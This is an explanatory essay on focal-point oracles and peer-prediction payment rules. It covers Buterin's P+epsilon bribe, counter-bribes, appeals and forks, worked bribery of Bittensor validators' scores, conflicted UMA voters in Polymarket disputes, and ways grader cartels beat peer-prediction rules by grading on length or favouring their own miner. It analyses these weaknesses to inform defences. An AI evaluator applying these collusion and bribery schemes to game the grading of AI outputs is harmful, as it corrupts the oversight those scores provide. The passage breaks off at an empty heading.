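Suppose two prisoners in separate rooms must each pick a number from the same list, which includes 14237, 90215 and 100000, and will go free only if they pick the same one. In *SchellingCoin*, Buterin (2014) expects most people to choose 100000 because it stands out and each prisoner knows that the other will notice it too. Such an answer is called a focal point, or a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling.

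Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using focal points to bring facts such as prices onto a blockchain, which has no direct access to them. Voters submit sealed answers, reveal them later, and earn a reward if they agree with most of the others. The truth should be the focal point, because strangers can arrive at it separately but would have to coordinate to give the same false answer.

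Developers still build on this idea. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, gives the basic payoff as a formula. A voter i with hᵢ tokens receives

+δ × hᵢ for voting with the majority, and −δ × hᵢ for voting against it

where δ is the fraction of the tokens at risk. If δ is 10 percent, a voter with 100 tokens gains or loses 10.

The focal answer is not always the true one. Kleros, a service that uses randomly drawn jurors with staked tokens to settle disputes, ran a pilot in which jurors decided whether images showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu from an internet meme. Someone submitted a portrait of a doge of Venice. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* points out that a juror who knew Venetian history might think the portrait qualified but still vote against it because the other jurors might not know that history. An evaluator who spots a subtle error in an AI model's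 answer has the same problem if the others are likely to miss it.

Jurors in the pilot could also see earlier votes on the blockchain, so late voters could have copied them. Kleros checked 26 split votes for signs of copying. Of the 35 votes on the losing side, 11 came after the majority was settled, compared with about 13 expected if voting order were random. The difference was too small to show that jurors were copying.

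### How a bribe can cost nothing

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) described a bribe that exploits the reward for agreement, an idea he credited to Andrew Miller. P is the normal reward and epsilon is a small extra amount. Suppose 99 voters each earn 10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises 11 to anyone who votes falsely and ends up in the minority, but nothing if the false answer wins.

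| | You vote truthfully | You vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote truthfully | 10 | 11, from the briber |
| Most others vote falsely | 0 | 10 |

Voting falsely pays more in both rows. If everyone votes falsely for that reason, the false answer wins 99 to 0, and the briber owes nothing because nobody is in the minority.

In 2014 Buterin dismissed a simpler bribe, a tiny payment to everyone who voted for a lie, because voters would struggle to all switch to the lie at once. The newer bribe avoids this difficulty because the briber covers voters' losses if the attack fails, so even a voter who is sure it will fail earns more by joining it.

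Voters must believe the briber's promise to pay. A trusted escrow agent could make it credible, as could a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically. The briber also needs a reserve, which in this example is 49 × 11 = 539, because at most 49 voters can vote falsely and still lose, and each would be owed 11.

The table leaves out the case where the other 98 voters split evenly. The last voter then decides the result and earns 10 either way, so any personal loss from a false result would be a reason to vote truthfully. *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, which DanielVarga (2015) posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a version of the game in which each voter loses 1 if the attack succeeds. A commenter noticed that 50 truthful and 49 false votes would then be stable, since nobody could gain by switching. The briber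 would have to pay the full 539.

Buterin replied in the comments that confusion and irrational voters would upset such a fine balance. He added that a voter's interest in the network's success counts only in proportion to their chance of casting the deciding vote. If a false result would cost a voter 100, and the voter has a 1 in 200 chance of deciding it, the expected loss from voting falsely is 0.5. The bribe adds 1, so the voter still gains by voting falsely. This reply is weaker for a Bittensor subnet where two or three validators hold most of the stake, because each has a good chance of deciding the result.

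### Deposits, counter-bribes and appeals

Paul Sztorc proposed that minority voters lose more of their deposits the closer the vote is, and all of them in a nearly even split. If each deposit is 1,000, the briber has to promise 1,011 instead of 11, and the reserve rises from 539 to 49,539. A successful attack would still be free, but fewer people could afford to attempt it.

Someone whom the false answer would harm could also bribe voters to vote truthfully. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the result as an auction in which only the briber whose side loses the vote pays. Suppose the attacker promises 20 to false voters if they lose, and a defender promises 15 to truthful voters if they lose. Each voter hopes to be on the losing side, which pays better, so the votes should split almost evenly.

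With many self-interested voters, the two choices pay the same when the false answer has a two-thirds chance of winning:

- Voting falsely: 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 20 = 13.3
- Voting truthfully: 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 15 = 13.3

The counter-bribe does not guarantee a truthful result, but the attacker now has a one-third chance of owing about 980. The forum post instead suggests that each voter would choose the side offering the higher bribe with probability 20/35, that bribe's share of the total. This behavior can't be stable in a large group, because the higher bidder would almost always win and voters would earn more by choosing the other side.

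Appeals make the briber's costs harder to predict. In Kleros, jurors who disagree with the final appeal lose a deposit, and those who agree share those deposits and the fees for their round (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021, *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*). Suppose three jurors share a fee of 30 and can each lose a deposit of 20. If two vote falsely and lose on appeal, the third receives 30 + 40 = 70. To buy the third juror's vote, the briber would have to promise more than 90 to cover the 70 and the juror's own deposit. Appeals also limit private agreements, since jurors can't make a deal with people who have not yet been drawn for the next round.

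But a briber with enough money can affect more than one round. Buterin had considered letting each round of voters decide who earned rewards in the round before. If a briber paid outright to corrupt one round far in the future, voters in earlier rounds would expect this and have a reason to vote as the briber wanted.

Attackers tried this kind of bribe in the Kleros pilot. Kleros reports "a fair amount of resistance", though it was judging its own system. The 2024 survey *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* nevertheless classifies the attack as theoretical.

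### Splitting the network

Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, proposed a last resort for verdicts that voters have corrupted. Anyone could challenge a verdict by putting down 50 times the normal reward. The network would then split into two copies, one for each answer, each with its own token. Users would decide which copy to keep using.

On the copy with the true answer, a successful challenger would gain 50 times the normal reward, truthful voters would earn five times as much as normal, and false voters would lose ten times the normal reward. If the normal reward were 10, a voter who expected the others to lie would earn 10 by joining them, but 550 by voting truthfully and making the challenge.

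These payoffs assume that users quickly abandon the false copy and its token becomes worthless. That is plausible if one copy lists a temperature of four billion degrees in San Francisco, but much less so if the copies differ on whether a text summary deserves 0.6 or 0.8, because users may not know which copy is right or care enough to find out.

Splits also need a cost, or a rich attacker could keep forcing them. For this reason, *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) proposes destroying some of the tokens staked on a dispute. Kleros can split its token as a fallback if a majority attack succeeds.

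### Why slashing works for blocks but not for opinions

Validators on a proof-of-stake blockchain, unlike those in Bittensor, confirm blocks of transactions. In the systems that Motepalli and Jacobsen studied, a block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have signed it. Two conflicting blocks can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake sign both, because any two groups that each hold two thirds of the stake must share at least a third.

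Each of those validators leaves two contradictory signatures. Anyone can submit the pair to the blockchain, which can then slash the validator's stake automatically. Nobody has to judge whether either block was good or why the validator signed it.

Buterin compares two votes in which 80 percent choose answer B. In the first, B is true and the other 20 percent are attackers. In the second, A is true and the 80 percent have taken bribes. The published votes are identical, so an automatic rule that slashed the bribed voters in the second case would also slash the honest voters in the first.

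Validators that confirm blocks can also be bribed, despite slashing. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built smart contracts that pay Ethereum validators to vote for a briber's block, leave the network, or bias its random numbers. A validator that votes only once, for the briber's block, avoids slashing because it signs nothing contradictory. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts*, a summary of the work, puts the cheapest bribe for replacing recent blocks at 0.09 ETH (about $334), assuming that validators accept any bribe slightly larger than their normal rewards.

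### What delegation adds

Delegation gives a briber fewer people to persuade. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organizations governed by token votes, notes that a few delegates often control much of the voting power. But it points out that delegates are usually known, at least by a pseudonym, so they have a reputation to lose. Small holders who vote for themselves are harder to reach, but they may sell their votes cheaply because they have little to lose and little influence.

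When delegators own most of a validator's stake, they bear most of the damage from a false vote, so a small bribe can win over the validator.

Delegators can also influence validators without an explicit bribe. In *Decentralization* (Lynham and Goodell, 2025), one node operator said that a large holder could spread tokens among several validators, each of which would know how much of its income depended on that holder. On many networks the largest delegator is the foundation that promotes the blockchain. In the study's survey, 38 percent of respondents said that support from such organizations always determined whether a network was profitable for them, and 76 percent said it always or usually did.

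### Why node operators see little collusion

Lynham and Goodell interviewed seven node operators and received 35 survey responses, 14 of them incomplete. They recruited mainly through private channels for validators in Cosmos, a family of connected proof-of-stake blockchains.

When an interviewer asked what stopped validators from forming a cartel against a foundation, one operator answered "money". Taking over a blockchain would destroy the value of its token, so validators would usually earn more by following the rules. Lynham and Goodell consider this the main protection in practice, but they don't think networks can rely on it. Token prices fall for unrelated reasons, which makes the cost of misconduct hard to identify, and stakers may decide that an attack is worth the cost.

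The explanation for the lack of collusion comes from that one operator, and others were less confident. One said there was typically nothing to stop collusion, and a single group could run ten validators under different names without anyone finding out. A survey respondent wrote that gaming the system had no downside unless the majority decided to punish it, which was "extremely rare". Validators also have a reason not to report their own collusion.

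A majority can vote to undo even automatic penalties. Lynham and Goodell report that votes on two Cosmos networks, Chihuahua and Persistence, reversed the slashing of validators that had signed conflicting blocks.

### Could the same bribe work on graded scores?

Nobody appears to have reported a P plus epsilon attack on Bittensor, but its payment formulas imply that one is possible. Suppose ten validators hold 10 percent of a subnet's stake each and would all honestly score miners X and Y at 0.8 and 0.2. Y's owner promises 7 alpha to each validator that scores them 0.4 and 0.6 instead, but pays nothing if at least six validators do so. With 147.6 alpha in the validators' pool, the full bonds penalty and no smoothing, a validator can expect these amounts in a round:

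| Other validators scoring falsely | Dividend for honest scores | Dividend for false scores | Dividend for false scores plus bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 |

False scores pay more in every row and in the cases the table omits. If all ten validators join, the owner pays no bribes and Y receives 60 percent of the miners' pay instead of 20 percent, an extra 59 alpha a round. The owner does worst if exactly four join. The bribes then cost 28 alpha, while Y's pay rises by only 5.6, a net loss of about 22. If five join, the bribes cost 35 alpha but Y's pay rises by 29.5, so the owner loses only 5.5.

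Commit-reveal would not prevent this, because the scores eventually become public and the briber can check them before paying. Smoothing would complicate the promise, since a validator's losses would continue for several rounds after a false score.

Graded scores also allow smaller lies than a yes-or-no vote does. Buterin noticed this problem in his 2014 design for reporting prices, which paid everyone whose answer fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Voters with an interest in the price could all shift their answers slightly and still be paid, which he called "micro-cheating". As remedies, he suggested rounding the answers and choosing voters with opposing interests. A briber in Bittensor could likewise ask validators for scores at the high end of the honest range, where they would lose little or nothing to clipping.

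Several of the defenses would probably be weaker in Bittensor than in a yes-or-no vote. Yuma Consensus pays at the end of each round, with no appeal to a larger jury. In the example, X's owner would lose 59 alpha a round and might offer a counter-bribe, but if 100 rival miners shared the loss, each would lose only about 0.6 and have less reason to offer one. The token's price is also less of a deterrent, because investors might never notice that a subnet was overpaying one of its many miners, whereas a takeover of a blockchain is public and could ruin its token.

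## What happened when Polymarket's dispute voters held bets on the outcome?

Whenever reporters compared the votes of Polymarket's dispute voters with their bets on the outcome, the two matched. There is much less evidence that these votes changed a result. Polymarket is a betting site, but its dispute voters stake tokens and gain by siding with the majority, much as validators do on Bittensor, a machine-learning network. The blockchain records the dispute voters' votes and many of their bets.

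### How a disputed bet reaches a vote

People on Polymarket trade shares in the answers to questions, such as whether two countries will sign a deal by a certain date. A Yes share pays a dollar if the final answer is Yes and nothing if it is No.

Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that this period lasts two hours to two days and that about 1.5 percent of proposals are challenged. Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that a first challenge normally starts a new round of proposals. A second challenge sends the question to UMA, an outside service whose token holders vote on disputed facts.

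UMA's voters must stake their tokens, and each token carries one vote. They submit sealed votes and open them later, over two to four days. OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the voting code, describes a rule in which an answer wins if turnout is high enough and more than half the votes support it. Otherwise the question goes to another round. The threshold has apparently since risen to 65 percent, according to a 2025 survey of decentralized prediction markets also titled *SoK*.

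After the vote, the system takes some stake from minority voters and stakers who did not vote and gives it to the majority. Polymarket describes this slashing as a penalty for incorrect votes. But Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that the winning vote defines the correct answer in such a system, so nothing independent can correct a manipulated vote.

The penalty was also small in the design that OpenZeppelin audited, at about 0.17 percent of a voter's stake per vote. Over 120 votes, the penalties were meant to cancel out a 20 percent annual staking reward. UMA now holds far more than 120 votes a year, so it may have changed the rate since.

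Suppose a voter has 100,000 UMA tokens, worth $51,000 at the May 2026 price of 51 cents, and also holds Yes shares that would pay $5,000. At the 2022 rate, voting Yes and losing would cost the voter about $85. Whatever the true answer, voting Yes is therefore profitable if it raises the chance of a Yes result by more than 1.7 percentage points. A voter with a tenth of the votes might raise it that much, but one with a thousandth rarely could. Unlike a P plus epsilon bribe, a bet pays only if the false answer wins, so it mainly tempts large voters.

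### What the reporters found

The Wall Street Journal examined these votes in May 2026, in an investigation by Osipovich and Kessler (2026), *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, gives its main figures:

- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.
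- At least 60 percent of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result.

According to the newsletter Market Briefs, more than 300 of the nearly 2,000 Polymarket disputes over a year included a voter who held a bet on the outcome.

The reporters used blockchain data, so they would have missed anyone who voted from one wallet and bet from another with no visible link between the two. The second and third figures are therefore minimums. The 60 percent figure covers voters who trade on Polymarket at all, whether or not they had bet on the disputes they judged. The one-in-five figure does not show how much those voters had at stake or how many votes they cast.

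Barron's, a sister publication of the Journal, found many more conflicts of interest. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports on a random sample of 50 questions that UMA voters had settled over a recent four-month period. In 36 of them, or 72 percent, at least one voter had an active bet, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

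Chance alone cannot explain the gap between 20 and 72 percent, since finding 72 percent in a random sample of 50 implies a true share of roughly 58 to 83 percent. Barron's, which used an AI coding tool to search the records, may have been better at linking wallets to bets. The problem may also have grown over time, which could make the figures differ because the Journal looked at a longer period. Or the two publications may have counted disputes or bets differently.

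UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes in question had not changed any outcome and were "meaningless to the final resolution". Polymarket said that only 0.21 percent of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the past 12 months, but those are the markets where a biased judge could do the most damage.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

People had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. The two countries were still negotiating in March when someone proposed settling the market as Yes. Others challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters chose Yes even though Polymarket had published a clarification that it was too early to settle it.

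ForkLog, a crypto news site, relayed a report that one large holder had cast 5 million votes through three accounts, a quarter of the total. Coinlive, summarizing an article by CoinDesk, instead blamed a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens. If 5 million votes were a quarter of the total, that wallet had about 6.5 percent. It may have been one of the three accounts, but neither report establishes this.

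Even a quarter of the votes could not have decided the result alone. At least as many other votes had to support Yes. Some of those voters may have misread the news, and others may have had bets of their own. *SoK* suggests that voters may also be afraid to vote for the truth when a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer, since they lose stake if that answer wins. One large voter can then get many others to vote the same way without paying them.

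According to Coinlive, the most successful trader on the question made just over $55,000 and the least successful lost about $73,000. BornTooLate.eth's tokens had cost more than $2 million, and the wallet had been accumulating them for over a year, so the holder is unlikely to have bought them just to win this bet. The holder still had the tokens after the vote and, having voted with the majority, lost none of them to slashing, so the cost to the holder was any fall in their value. A fall of 3 percent would have cost $60,000, more than the top trader's profit. There is no public evidence that the holder was that trader.

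Polymarket agreed that the result contradicted its own clarification but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure". It called the situation unprecedented and promised to prevent a repeat, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Devor reports that in another case Polymarket did refund traders, after UMA reached a verdict that Polymarket considered wrong.

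This is the clearest wrong verdict among the disputes described here. There is fairly good evidence that a large holder helped produce it, but only weak evidence that a bet was the motive.

### How much would it cost to buy a verdict?

UMA's design relies on it costing more to buy control of a vote than the buyer could gain from it. All UMA tokens were worth about $46 million in May 2026, down 98 percent from their 2021 peak. ForkLog's figures imply that about 20 million tokens were cast in the Ukraine vote. If the same number were cast against a new buyer, the buyer would need about 37 million tokens to reach 65 percent. At 51 cents each, these would cost $19 million, but buying them would push the price up considerably because they are about two fifths of all the tokens.

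An existing group could do it without buying anything. *SoK* found in 2025 that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6 percent of the votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65 percent.

The possible profit is harder to estimate. In June 2026 a dispute arose over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent" peace. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) valued the market at $345 million. If that figure is trading volume, as such headline figures usually are, it overstates the money that depended on the verdict, because the same shares can change hands many times. *SoK* also warns that each successful attack could lower the token's price and make the next one cheaper.

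### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Polymarket users could bet on whether Strategy, a company known for holding large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. On June 1 the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million. People had by then traded more than $60 million on the question, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026).

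Traders who had bet on Yes pointed out that Strategy's bitcoin sale took place before the deadline. Those who had bet on No replied that nobody could confirm it until afterward. On June 1 Polymarket added a note to the question saying that confirmation outside the time frame "does not qualify". Two proposals to resolve the question as No had already been challenged, so it went to UMA's voters, and 98.6 percent of the voting power supported No. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes one trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, as saying that the note had forced the voters to ratify Polymarket's reading.

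Voters with bets are unlikely to have decided this dispute. Excluding everyone with a bet on No would have brought No below 65 percent only if those people had cast 96 of its 98.6 percentage points. But the near-unanimous vote doesn't show that No was right, because Polymarket's note gave voters an obvious answer to agree on. The disagreement was about what the question meant, since nobody seriously disputed that the sale took place in May.

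A similar thing had happened in March, when people traded about $12 million on whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation. Devor reports that a voter with about a tenth of the votes announced on the chat service Discord that it was voting Yes, and the implied chance of Yes peaked at 96.5 percent. Polymarket then published a clarification favoring No. Dozens of voters switched, and No won. Sealed voting made little difference because voters could still announce their votes.

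Two of the voters who chose No in that dispute had also bet on No. This gave them a conflict of interest, but they voted as Polymarket's clarification suggested, and so did many others.

### Do only traders know enough to judge?

UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a well-known voter who goes by Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on questions while holding bets on them, but defended the practice, telling the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

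Voters who hold bets on a question may be better informed about it. The Strategy dispute depended on whether "by May 31" applied to the sale or to its confirmation, and someone who has traded dozens of such contracts will know how Polymarket has interpreted similar wording before. A person with money on the question also has a reason to read the rules and look for evidence, while an ordinary token holder gains little from that effort and can follow the expected majority.

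A trader can understand these contracts without having a bet on the one in dispute. If the Journal's figures are close to complete, most active voters trade on Polymarket, but in about four fifths of disputes no voter had a bet on the result. Knowledgeable voters without a direct conflict would then be available for most disputes. Barron's higher figure makes this less certain, but even a dispute with one conflicted voter may have many others with no bet on it.

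Another way to test the argument is to ask AI models, which have no bets. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models the rules of 259 disputed questions and told them to search the web only for information from before UMA's decision. They ran each model three times and took the majority answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final result on 232 questions, or 89.6 percent, and the worst agreed on 71.4 percent.

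This suggests that an outsider who reads the rules and searches the web can usually reach the same verdict as the token holders, but it does not show that either is right. The models may have found Polymarket's clarifications or traders' arguments online, and UMA's voters may have relied on the same material. Many of the disputes were probably easy, too, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. The 27 questions on which DeepSeek disagreed with the result would be worth checking for wrong verdicts, or for cases where traders had information the model lacked.

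### What the reforms changed

In August 2025, UMA introduced limits on who may propose answers to Polymarket questions. Nechepurenko explains that each question can now have a list of approved proposers, and a setting determines whether the list applies. The change addresses careless and premature proposals but does not affect who may vote or whether voters may bet.

Nechepurenko counted challenges to first proposals through November 2025 for each version of the software that connects Polymarket to UMA. Only V4 uses the system that allows approved lists:

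| Version | First proposals | Challenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,006 | 22 | 0.7% |
| V2 | 27,831 | 711 | 2.6% |
| V3.1 | 12,916 | 102 | 0.8% |
| NegRisk | 60,546 | 625 | 1.0% |
| V4 | 55,132 | 144 | 0.3% |

V4 has the lowest share, as one would expect if the limits worked, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reform. The versions were in use at different times and may have handled different kinds of questions, and the records do not show whether the list applied to each V4 question.

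Disputes have become more common since then. Market Briefs reports that 230 Polymarket contracts went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, compared with 79 six months earlier. By mid-May, the 2026 total had passed 1,150 disputed markets, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket was growing quickly during this period, so the increase does not mean that the limits failed.

Polymarket's newer US platform does not use UMA, but its international site, which handles most of the trading, still did in June 2026. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the UMA process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

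Other betting sites settle questions without token votes. Kalshi, a US competitor, settles all its questions itself, so its customers must trust the company. Hyperliquid, a blockchain with its own betting markets, has its validators run software that reads the answer from a source chosen in advance. This suits questions about prices or scores, but such software would be hard to use for deciding whether an agreement is permanent.

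Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote but letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer found the verdict wrong, the voters who had supported it would lose their stake, which would be used to compensate traders. Voters would then risk a penalty for being wrong, not just for being in the minority. The system would accept a disputed question only if the stake needed to control the vote was at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. The proof that manipulation would be unprofitable depends on the reviewer being competent and having no bet on the question.

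### What would show that a bet changed the verdict

An honest trader who believes the answer is Yes will buy Yes shares and then vote Yes. The perfect match Barron's found between bets and votes is therefore to be expected from honest voters as well as biased ones.

Trading profits don't prove that anyone influenced a vote either, because good judgment about how disputes will end could produce them. DL News found that prominent members of a trading group on Discord had won thousands of dollars on disputed questions and rarely lost money on them. One member, Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners on seven such questions but denied any wrongdoing.

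A recount without the conflicted votes is more informative and is the natural way to check Lambur's claim. Suppose Yes wins with 70 percent of the votes, including 20 percentage points from people who hold Yes shares. Without them, Yes has 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5 percent. Yes is still ahead but falls short of the 65 percent needed to settle the question, so there would have been another round. Whether the conflicted votes "changed the outcome" then depends on whether avoiding another round counts as a change. A recount can also underestimate the influence of conflicted voters, because it still includes the votes of anyone who followed a large holder's public announcement.

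A vote that changed the result may have changed it to the right answer, and checking this requires a judgment that doesn't depend on the voters. For the Ukraine question, the public record of whether the two governments had agreed was enough. A public record would not be enough for the 2025 question of whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July, on which people traded more than $200 million. They could all see his dark jacket and trousers but disagreed about whether they were a suit. The answer "No" won. Some traders blamed concentrated voting power, and Lambur denied any manipulation.

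The best test would compare the same voters' decisions with and without a bet. Independent readers who knew neither the bets nor the votes would first decide each question from the rules and the evidence available at the time. If voters departed from those decisions more often when they had a bet, and mostly in the direction that paid them, honest belief alone would not explain the pattern well. The data would also have to include the size and timing of each bet, since buying shares after learning how a large holder will vote is different from having bought them months earlier. No published study appears to have done this, although most of the votes and many of the bets are public.

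## Can payment rules make honest reports pay better than coordinated ones?

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to make honest reports pay better than coordinated false ones. Both Opentensor and Inference Labs have suggested it for Bittensor. Like the rules of Bittensor and UMA, these rules compare evaluators' reports with one another. The better ones reward more than agreement and can make careful grading pay more than giving every answer the same grade, but they cannot guarantee that it pays more than every other plan the evaluators might agree on.

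### Paying for agreement

Suppose two graders separately label an AI model's answers as good or bad. Half the answers are good, and each grader is right 80 percent of the time. Both are right on 64 percent of the answers and both are wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. If each grader is paid 1 for each agreement, honest graders each earn 0.68 per answer on average. If both always say "good", they each earn 1 per answer without reading the answers.

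Honesty is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither grader gains by changing strategy alone. A grader who always reports "good" matches an honest partner only half the time. But it is also an equilibrium for both graders to always report "good", and this pays them more than honesty does.

Paying for agreement also discourages unusual opinions. If 90 percent of the answers are good, a grader who thinks an answer is bad should still expect the other grader to call it good 62 percent of the time. The grader then earns more by saying "good" than by reporting honestly.

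Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser addressed this second problem in 2005 with the original peer prediction method, which pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives an example in which customers review a plumber who does good work about 75 percent of the time. A review that matches another customer's earns $1.54 if it is positive and $2.62 if it is negative, and a review that doesn't match earns nothing. An honest review then earns $1 more on average than a false one, whether or not the customer was satisfied. But if all the customers agree to leave negative reviews, each earns $2.62, compared with about $1.40 for honest reviews.

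### Subtracting agreement across tasks

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to remove the reward for always saying the same thing. As Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) explain in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, the rule pays 1 if two graders' labels match on an answer they both graded. It then subtracts 1 if the first grader's label for a second answer matches the second grader's label for a third. On average, each grader earns

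P(labels match on the same answer) − P(labels match on different answers)

| What both graders do | Match on the same answer | Match on different answers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap the labels | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Say "good" if the answer is long (half are) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A grader who always says "good" also earns 0 when paired with an honest partner, so that strategy no longer pays, whether one grader uses it or both do. But graders who call every good answer bad and every bad answer good earn as much as honest ones, and graders who go by length earn 0.50, nearly three times as much. Honest graders could earn that only if they never made a mistake. If a share q of the answers is long, going by length pays 2q(1 − q), which is more than the honest graders' 0.18 whenever between 10 and 90 percent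 of the answers are long.

A cartel's most useful cue is the miner's identity. A Bittensor validator sends its questions to the miners directly, so it knows whose answer it is grading. Suppose two validators call every answer from their own miner good and grade the rest honestly. Their miner supplies 10 percent of the answers, and its work is no better than average. The validators' labels match 71.2 percent of the time when they grade the same answer and 50.5 percent of the time when they grade different answers. Each earns the difference, 0.207 per answer, compared with 0.18 for honesty. They also keep whatever extra their miner earns from the inflated grades. This favoritism pays better than honesty until the cartel's miners supply 64 percent of the answers.

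### What the Correlated Agreement mechanism guarantees

The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule can also reward misreporting when there are more than two possible grades. On a five-point scale, a grader who gives an essay a 1 should expect others to give it a 1 or a 2. Two graders could therefore earn more by reporting every 2 as a 1, because they would then match even when one thought the essay deserved a 1 and the other a 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses and found that the condition that makes merging grades this way unprofitable held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

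Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance would produce. For grades i and j, it uses

Δᵢⱼ = P(one grader observes i and the other observes j) − P(i) × P(j)

Reports i and j match if Δᵢⱼ is positive. The mechanism subtracts matches across different tasks, as before. In the two-label example, only identical labels have a positive Δ, so the two rules are the same.

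Shnayder and colleagues prove that two graders can't earn more on average than they would by both reporting honestly. They also prove that the graders earn less on average if either one's reports don't depend on what it observed. Strategies that use the observation, such as swapping labels, may earn as much as honesty.

Honest graders earn the sum of all the positive Δs. Any other pair of strategies earns the sum of some selection of Δs, which can't be larger. If one grader always gives the same report, the selection consists of entire rows or columns, each of which adds up to zero, so the pair earns zero.

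The theorem assumes that graders can observe only the quality of an answer, so grading by length does not contradict it. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that real graders could use length instead. They show that honesty still pays best if the positive Δs for quality add up to more than those for any other cue. The example does not meet this condition, because the totals are 0.18 for quality and 0.50 for length.

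The theorem also assumes that all tasks look alike in advance. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, note that researchers commonly assume graders use the same strategy on every task, reasoning that the designer can shuffle the tasks. Shuffling would not stop a validator from recognizing its own miner.

When tasks differ in kind, Correlated Agreement can pay less for honest reports than for dishonest ones, even without a cartel. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) applied it to three constructed questions with different patterns of answers. Honest graders lost 0.08 per question on average, while a pair in which one grader always gave the same answer gained 0.15. Their corrected version calculates Δ separately for each kind of question, so the designer must know the pattern of answers for each kind or estimate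 it from many reports.

### Why swapped labels are hard to rule out

If 70 percent of the answers look good to graders in one subnet and 30 percent do in another, with everything else reversed in the same way, then honest reports from the first look exactly like reports from the second in which every grader swaps "good" and "bad." A designer who doesn't know which subnet the reports come from must pay the same for both sets, so honesty can't earn strictly more than swapping in both subnets.

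Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, study payment rules that work without knowing how often each observation occurs. They prove that for any non-trivial rule of this kind, and any relabeling that the participants might agree on, there is some setting in which the relabeling pays at least as much as honesty.

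Kong and Schoenebeck also designed a rule that comes close to this limit. Participants give their own reports and predict one another's. They earn strictly more when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except relabeling, which pays the same. Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabeling unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination.

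*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) studies the case of two labels, one more common than the other. It shows that a designer who knows how often each label occurs can, in general, make honest reporting earn strictly more than any other equilibrium.

Relabeling is probably a minor threat to Bittensor, because a cartel wants to reward its own miners, and swapping every label would reward bad miners in general.

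### Cheap cues and spot checks

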